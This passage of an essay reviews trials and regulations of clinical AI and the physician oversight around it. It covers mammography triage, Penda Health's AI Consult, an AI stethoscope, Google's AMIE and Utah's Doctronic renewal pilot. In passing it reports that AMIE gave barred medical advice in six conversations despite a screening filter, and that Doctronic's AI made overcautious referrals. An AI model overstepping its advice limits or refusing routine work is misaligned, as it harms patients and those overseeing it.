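The table compares the results. Interval cancers are those found between screenings, after a mammogram that radiologists read as clear. They count as missed in the sensitivity figures. The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the interval cancers from HealthDay, and sensitivity and specificity from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results in the last two rows, which cover only the first 80,033 women.

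| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers (confidence interval 9 to 51). The extra cancers could have been harmless tumours, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also compared interval cancers. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, or about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading, and it did. Diagnostic Imaging reports a 27 per cent drop in the more aggressive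 types of invasive interval cancer, but this is based on even fewer women.

The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with some caution. With AI support, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Some were probably diagnosed earlier than they would otherwise have been, while others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises in both cases because it counts every cancer that screening finds. If the AI-supported group has fewer cancers at its next screening, that would suggest earlier detection.

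### What the radiologists no longer decided

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so a physician still decided whether to recall each woman. The AI determined which mammograms got a second reading. On Liu and Liu's scale, Transpara was at A1 when it marked a suspicious area. It was at A3 when it assigned a woman a single reader, because nobody authorized that for her in particular. Responsibility for that assignment traces back to the people who set the cut-off at 10.

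Under the MASAI rule, only mammograms with a score of 10 get a second reader, who can catch cancers the first one misses. *Performance across different versions* compared how two versions of Transpara had scored past mammograms. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0 per cent of the interval cancers. More than half of the women with interval cancers would therefore have had a single reader. A second reader might not have helped them much, since some of these cancers were probably invisible at the time.

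The newer version gave 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and gave that score to about the same share of interval cancers as the older version did. A software update can therefore change which women get two readers even if the hospital keeps the same rule. A radiologist would have no reason to notice, because the mammograms she receives would look no different.

Tests of deferral systems such as CoDoC combined an AI's output with old readings, but the MASAI researchers recorded what radiologists did after an algorithm had sorted their cases. The radiologists' accuracy did not fall overall, despite concerns that sorting would reduce it. But they also had the AI's findings, so the trial cannot show whether single reading would have worked as well without them.

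The trial also doesn't show how departments will use the time they save. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers suggests that radiologists could spend it on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. That would help other patients, but a radiologist reading a mammogram alone would have no more time for it than when a colleague was checking her work.

### Warnings that clinicians could ignore

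Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship but are not physicians. In early 2024 Penda gave them an AI that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

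The second version, AI Consult, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks what she has written. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means advice that she can choose to open. A red warning appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues, but she can leave her decision unchanged. Penda had first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

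Penda randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics to AI Consult between January and April 2025. The tool also ran silently for the others, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. The AI group had 57 clinicians and the other group had 49. The paper's abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The error rates below are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits per averted error that Korom and colleagues report for the main period, from March onwards.

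| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The raters saw only the written record, so a clinician who examined a child properly but wrote little down could seem to have made an error. AI Consult encouraged longer notes, and by the end of the study notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in histories, may therefore come from better record-keeping. The raters also agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

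Patients' own reports showed no clear difference between the groups. When Penda called eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group were not feeling better, though about 60 per cent of patients did not respond. Visits took longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

### How Penda got clinicians to respond

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first weeks the rate was 35 to 40 per cent both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who could not, which meant that those who could see them were hardly acting on them.

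In March Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers showed each clinician in the AI group her left-in-red rate and her rank among her peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at 40 per cent in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3 per cent in the first month, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7 per cent. Penda had also made the software faster and the warnings more reliable, so the coaching and ranking may not explain all of the improvement.

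Clinicians also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the AI group, while it remained at 45 to 50 per cent in the other group. This is encouraging because a clinician who has learned from earlier warnings can better judge the next one. But clinicians may also have learned to write records that the AI is less likely to flag.

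The left-in-red rate is a poor measure of judgement, because it counts a justified override the same as a careless one. The physician raters found clinically meaningful errors in 68.1 per cent of the treatment plans that clinicians left in red, so nearly a third had none. One clinician complained that she got red warnings for prescribing injections even after she had recorded that the patient vomited everything. She could improve her ranking by obeying such a warning. The raters also found errors in 33.6 per cent of the treatment plans that ended green.

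Clinicians can decide whether to ignore a warning only if they see it. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the AI group. AI Consult had issued several red warnings to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the warnings were not yet reliably visible and Penda was not tracking acknowledgements. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version had flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination.

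### A larger test of patients' outcomes

A second trial at Penda mainly measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

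Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 per cent of the control group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

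The AI group's records were again better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Michigan Public (2026) reports one visit in which a Penda clinician named Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her find a heart problem in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. At most 195 of the unjustified decisions could have been ones that followed the advice fully, so the panel considered at least 521 of the 805 complete or partial departures from the advice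 unjustified.

This is the clearest evidence from ordinary care that clinicians can use their final authority badly. It may overstate the problem, because a panel working from the record does not know what the patient said or whether the family could afford the medicine. But unrecorded reasons are unlikely to explain most of the 521 decisions.

Penda introduced no additional incentives to follow the AI during this trial. That makes it a better test of what clinicians do when nobody is ranking them, and may help explain why the benefit was small. The benefit may also have been small because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network. If any clinicians in the control group had used AI Consult before, they may have kept some of the habits they learned from it.

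### A stethoscope that GPs could leave unused

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of an AI stethoscope that clinicians used only when they chose to. The researchers randomly assigned 96 general practices with 701,933 registered patients to receive the stethoscope and training in its use, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to carry on as usual. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then produce yes-or-no results, one each for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease.

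After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). They also had not diagnosed more cases in the community, where patients can start treatment before they need an emergency admission.

The clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, about 13 for each of the 972 users, covering fewer than 2 per cent of registered patients. In some practices, use declined over the year. One of the lead researchers, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, attributes the decline to extra steps and poor integration with the electronic records. Clinicians had to install an app on their own phones and connect it to the device, which is inconvenient in a short appointment.

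Medcalf gives inconsistent use as the main reason for the lack of effect, but low use is only part of the explanation. The trial also had an ambitious target. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect a 22 per cent increase in heart failure diagnoses, according to the trial protocol. The practices with the stethoscope recorded 1,342 new cases, so a 22 per cent increase would be about 300 additional diagnoses, or one for every 43 examinations. The researchers had assumed that each practice would examine at least 60 patients a year with the stethoscope, and the practices averaged about 133 examinations.

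Medcalf reports nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure and three times as many of irregular heart rhythms among patients whom clinicians examined with the device as among those they did not. Eko Health, the manufacturer, gives higher figures in *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), with 2.3 times as many diagnoses of heart failure and 3.5 times as many of atrial fibrillation.

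These comparisons are much weaker than the randomized one. The protocol let clinicians decide which patients to examine with the stethoscope and set no criteria for the choice. A GP is more likely to use it on a patient who is breathless and has swollen ankles than on one with a sore knee. The breathless patient is also more likely to have heart failure, so the examined group would contain more cases even if the algorithms gave random answers. Kelshiker and colleagues describe the association with use as independent, which normally means that it remained after adjustment for other recorded differences, but records rarely capture how worried the GP was.

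A fairer test would let GPs choose whom to examine and then randomly show or hide the AI's answer, so that GPs had the same kind of suspicion about all the patients. It would also show whether GPs change their plans when the AI contradicts them, which a count of diagnoses cannot show.

### Better outcomes without more control

The best results came from MASAI, where clinicians could not decide how the AI used its score. At Penda, where clinicians could reject the AI's advice, error rates fell most after managers began to monitor how often they rejected it. In TRICORDER, where clinicians could leave the AI unused, it made no measurable difference to the number of diagnoses. The studies also differed in the disease, the AI, the clinicians' training and the outcome, so together they are not good evidence that patients do better when clinicians have less choice. Nobody has randomized clinicians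 to different degrees of discretion over the same AI.

An accurate AI can improve outcomes without any contribution from the clinician, so better outcomes would not show that clinicians were in control. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading by two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). A radiologist who signed whatever that AI proposed would have found about as many cancers as the two radiologists did, without influencing any of the results.

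The same is true of the 1,000 red warnings at Penda. The panel found fault with 716 of the decisions clinicians actually made, whereas a clinician who obeyed every warning without reading it would have followed poor advice in 42 cases. By that standard, blind obedience would have been a large improvement, but it would also have removed the only safeguard in those 42 cases.

Outcomes can also be poor when doctors have control. The British GPs decided when to use the stethoscope and how to act on its result, so they had more freedom than the Swedish radiologists. Their patients did not measurably benefit from that freedom, perhaps because the GPs used it mostly to avoid an awkward device.

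To find out whether clinicians are in control, researchers have to look at the cases in which the AI was wrong. In a programme like MASAI, this includes counting how many women with cancer but a low AI score the single reader recalled, and how many of the AI's marks on healthy tissue the reader dismissed. At Penda, the cases include the 42 warnings that gave poor advice and the visits that ended with a green rating despite an error. Researchers would also need to count how often clinicians rejected good advice.

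Control over allocation needs a separate test, because a radiologist can read mammograms well and still have no say in which ones a colleague also reads. A screening programme could let her request a second reader for any woman, whatever the AI score, and record how often she does so and what the colleague finds. If she never requests one, the score may be reliable, or she may lack the time to question it. The programme could distinguish between these explanations by sending a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second reader anyway.

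## Physician sign-off on AI consultations and prescriptions

In the trials in Sweden, Kenya and Britain, a clinician saw the patient or read the mammogram herself. In a newer arrangement, the AI deals with the patient and a physician signs off the result. Google tested this with actors playing patients in 2025, and patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions this way since about January 2026. The physician has final authority in both cases, but most of what she knows about the patient comes from the AI she is checking.

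### An AI that may ask but not advise

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat, that is barred from giving individual medical advice. The paper defines this as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. The system has three programs. The first takes the history, asks further questions to decide between possible diagnoses, and invites the patient to correct its summary. The second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. The third writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

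A primary care physician later opens the case and sees the transcript, note and draft message. She can edit the note and message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient should not receive a diagnosis until the physician has approved it, which corresponds to A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. The physician doesn't have to be available during the conversation, so she can review several cases whenever she has time.

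The researchers used 60 scenarios, half about conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to handle independently and half about other conditions. Actors played each patient three times, once with the AI, once with one of 20 early-career physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as the AI and wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results.

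| | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct (scored by a program) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

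The AI did better than the clinicians on most measures, but the comparison favours it because physicians normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient in front of them, and the early-career physicians found it hard not to. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't reproduce existing practice and probably underestimates clinicians. The AI also gave some advice in six of its 60 conversations, even though a program screened its replies. In a real clinic, those six patients would have received advice that no physician had approved.

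### What the reviewing physicians changed

The reviewers used their authority often. On average, they thought 40 per cent of the sections in a note needed edits likely to matter clinically. But they asked for a follow-up consultation in only four of the AI's 60 cases.

Independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four cases, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. The edits had less effect on the treatment plans. The raters approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the AI's cases, and most often objected to how she had edited the notes.

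Some edits may still have protected patients. In one case, the AI's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. Reviewers often added such warnings, whoever had written the note. One warning could matter more to a patient than several changes to a list of diagnoses, so counting better and worse lists isn't enough to judge whether the review was worthwhile.

Reviewers also shortened the AI's notes, for example by deleting its justification for the diagnoses. This is understandable, since the notes were long, but a colleague who later doubts a diagnosis would have to reconstruct the reasons for it from the transcript.

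A reviewer can compare the note with the transcript, but the transcript has no answers to questions the AI did not ask. The reviewer has to notice what is missing and then make the effort to contact the patient. Each scenario had ten warning symptoms that a careful clinician should cover, and the AI covered 64.2 per cent of them, more than either group of clinicians. Independent raters thought the AI had collected too little information in only four cases, so the reviewers were not obviously careless in asking for so few consultations.

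Physicians reviewing the AI's cases took about 40 per cent less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. The researchers told the reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, but no real patient could be harmed if they missed something. The researchers also planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often physicians would approve a dangerous message.

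### Utah's agreement on repeat prescriptions

Doctronic is a New York company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025, despite being titled a draft. It relaxes certain state rules for 12 months so that the AI can authorize renewals, and allows one extension of up to a year. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

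A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks her up in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

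The list has about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant, and the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which it proposes a mandatory blood test.

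Under the agreement, physicians gradually review less, and later.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from this plan. Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10 per cent of cases are sampled in phase two. The signed text uses a count of patients across all drugs and requires review of every renewal in phase two, but sets no deadline for it. On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI moves from A2 to A3 when phase two begins.

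The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. The state therefore has to judge whether the results justify less review. The state can end the agreement at any time.

In every phase, the AI must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside guidelines, looks complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing complications. It must do the same if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. A pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to a Doctronic physician. These last two routes matter most when the AI has missed a problem.

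### Who answers for a renewal

Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any resulting claims against the state offices involved. The state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for authorizing renewals without a licence. It also waives certain penalties for a clinician who is only the named prescriber, provided she relies on the AI and does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

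Under the waiver, a physician may put her name to a decision she had no part in, and the licensing division will not discipline her for it. The usual worry is the opposite, that a physician will be blamed for a decision she didn't control. If she calls the patient to clear up a doubt, the waiver no longer covers her. That is reasonable, because she is then practising medicine in the ordinary way, but it gives the most protection to the physician who knows least about the patient. The waiver also does not settle who would pay if a patient were injured.

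Doctronic's terms of service made this worse by declaring that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memorandum, the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms that clarify liability.

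Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but insurance helps an injured patient only if somebody is legally liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a physician who signs a prescription, because courts have barely considered the question.

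### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9 per cent. They agreed with 69 per cent of the AI's referrals and considered the other 31 per cent overly cautious. The state office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

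A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had queried and in most cases considered the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two therefore approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. Out of every 100 requests, the first physician approved about 66, the second approved another four, and neither approved about two of the recommended renewals.

The 97 per cent approval rate is biased upward, because a second opinion on only the queried cases can raise the rate but not lower it. Fierce Healthcare does not describe a second review of the renewals the first physician approved, which might have lowered it. According to the state's slides, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Testing this would require two physicians to review the same random sample of cases independently.

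The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot a recent hospital stay and the AI hadn't elicited it, the physician could approve the renewal in good faith and be counted as agreeing with the AI. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

About three months into its Doctronic pilot, Utah reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

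In October 2026, about nine months after the launch, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every Doctronic renewal, even though phase one covers only 250 patients. Either few people had used the service or the state was keeping full review for longer than the agreement required. Either would be a good reason not to treat the early results as evidence about renewals without prior approval.

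### Physicians' objections and the replies

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and benefit, without which a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when renewing a drug, so that a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it.

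A day later, the state refused to suspend the programme. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask about side effects and interactions, and that a physician still checked every renewal. They said the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

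This answers the objection for phase one only. The board was worried about refills without a physician's assessment, which phases two and three are designed to test. The state's better argument is that it requires consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, but that argument relies heavily on results from 250 patients.

The May 2026 memorandum addresses a more specific criticism, that the AI doesn't see the patient's full medical record. The state office concedes that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney function, a new diagnosis or a doctor's decision to stop the drug, and that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the programme treats. But it points out that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's record. It also points out that busy clinics often approve refills with little individual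 review, which implies that the AI should be compared with a hurried clinician rather than a careful one.

That comparison is fair, and it would justify the programme if the aim were to do no worse than a hurried refill, but the board wants every refill to include a proper assessment. The state office considered refusing renewals unless the AI could obtain the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video consultation. It rejected this because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of the two options and document why they decline.

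The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and the case would go to a physician if any answer was worrying. They would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. These proposals respond to the board's concerns. The state's slides mention one drug removed from the list, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

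National organisations objected too. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Utah board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Doctronic's founders reply that delays also harm patients. One of them, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulties in getting the prescription. Those difficulties include the cost of the drug, which faster renewals don't change, so the figure is a poor guide to how many lives the programme could save. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's main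 published evidence is a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. The study didn't cover renewals and doesn't show that the AI is safer than a physician.

### What a monthly sample can find

In phase three, physicians would no longer see most renewals. If, for example, the AI issued 10,000 renewals with ten errors among them and physicians reviewed a random 5 per cent, the 500 renewals they read would contain half an error on average, with a 60 per cent chance of containing none. Doubling the sample to 10 per cent would raise the average to one error, but there would still be a 35 per cent chance of the sample containing none.

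Sampling works much better when errors are common. If the 10,000 renewals contained 100 errors, a 5 per cent sample would include about five, and the chance of missing them all would be below 1 per cent. A monthly sample can therefore warn the state if the AI suddenly gets much worse. But finding no errors in 500 renewals is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range), or 60 errors in 10,000.

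The same arithmetic applies to the earlier phases. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong and each patient has one renewal, there is a 78 per cent chance that the first 250 renewals contain no errors. Phase one can reveal frequent mistakes, but it could easily end without revealing any of the rare and serious ones.

As with the sampled X-rays, a patient whose renewal is wrong gets little protection. Even if a physician happens to review it, the patient may already have taken most of a 30-day supply by then.

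At one minute per renewal, though, a physician would need 167 hours to review all 10,000, or about 17 hours for each error if she recognised every one. A 5 per cent sample would take just over eight hours and find half an error on average. The time per error is the same, so sampling saves time only by leaving the other errors undiscovered.

Physicians could find more errors in the same time by concentrating on dangerous drugs. If 1,000 of the renewals were for blood thinners and similar medicines, and these contained six of the ten errors, reviewing all 1,000 before issue would take 17 hours and could prevent all six errors. The state's proposals for blood thinners partly follow this approach. The approach depends on knowing where errors are likely, so reviewing a smaller random sample of the other renewals would still be useful.

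### Oversight after the launch

Utah has at least written down what happens after the first months. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of clinical AI deployments in which none of 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing. The review proposes a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

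Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which overstates the finding. A hospital may monitor its software without describing this in a paper, especially if the researchers wrote the paper soon after the launch. But even if the gap is only in the reporting, other hospitals cannot learn from these 12 studies how to keep clinicians involved. Yesil also gives neither the review's title nor its authors, which makes his claim hard to check.

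Some physicians want to approve every consequential order themselves. In *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), the cancer specialist Johnetta Blakely accepts AI for transcribing visits, handling records and supporting decisions, but insists that a physician review any high-stakes order and click the button that places it. "If my name is on an order, it's my responsibility", she says, to make sure it was right for the patient at the time.

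Blakely's rule suits chemotherapy, where a wrong dose can kill and the physician knows the patient. It is harder to defend for 10,000 renewals of allergy tablets and blood-pressure pills, where a physician who has to click all day may stop reading. Blakely also expects the physician to have reviewed the order before approving it, but a hospital can record who clicked much more easily than whether that person read the order.

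Utah is moving the other way. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, which its AI selects from a scan of the patient's face and a medical history. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee these reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's were at the start. Every prescription will carry a clinician's name, even though no clinician writes it. After the first 100 patients, a pharmacist won't be able to tell from the name whether a physician has looked at the case, as they can with one of Blakely's orders.

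## What laws and professional rules require of the deciding physician

Rules on clinical AI may require that a particular clinician makes the decision, that she can override the AI, that she has access to its reasons, or that a record proves she reviewed the case. Her name on a prescription is enough to satisfy some of these rules. Few of the rules specify who is liable when she and the AI are both wrong, so courts have to apply the older law of negligence.

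### A named decider

*Beyond the Algorithm* quotes the World Health Organization's position that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Two American states have passed laws that apply a narrower version of this principle to insurers. An insurer may refuse to pay for a scan ordered by a physician because it considers the scan medically unnecessary, and insurers increasingly use software to make that assessment.

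Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to individually review denials based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which includes software as well as colleagues.

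Both laws protect the decision of the insurer's reviewing physician, not the treating physician's. Suppose the smoker's physician orders a chest scan and the insurer's AI proposes a refusal. If the insurer's physician considers the case and agrees with the AI, the refusal is lawful, even though the only physician who has met the patient wanted the scan. The treating physician can appeal, but neither law gives her final authority.

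California's law restricts the AI's refusals but not its approvals. An insurer can therefore give the AI standing permission to approve requests and send its physicians only the cases in which a patient might be refused coverage. This is a sensible use of the physicians' time, but it doesn't ensure that they have enough time for each case. A medical director who has to review 400 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day, for example, has 72 seconds for each.

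The medical associations focus more on the treating physician. The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of physicians, revised its statement on AI in October 2025 to adopt the principle of a "physician in the loop", who reviews the AI's output and keeps the final say. The American Medical Association's policy calls for specified points at which a qualified human intervenes, and wants them earlier in a patient's care when the potential harm is greater. It defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. A junior physician who has a licence but has always worked with AI advice might not meet this test, a concern raised by the kidney specialists whom Samhammer and colleagues interviewed. Neither association can impose its policy on a hospital.

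### The power to override

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what the human must be able to do. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which generally include AI in medical devices and diagnostics (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). Article 14 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

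Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these safeguards. In the first Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training. The power to override is a more concrete safeguard. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a hypothetical program that clears some prostate scans by itself, where users should be able to reject a result, send the scan to a radiologist and record why.

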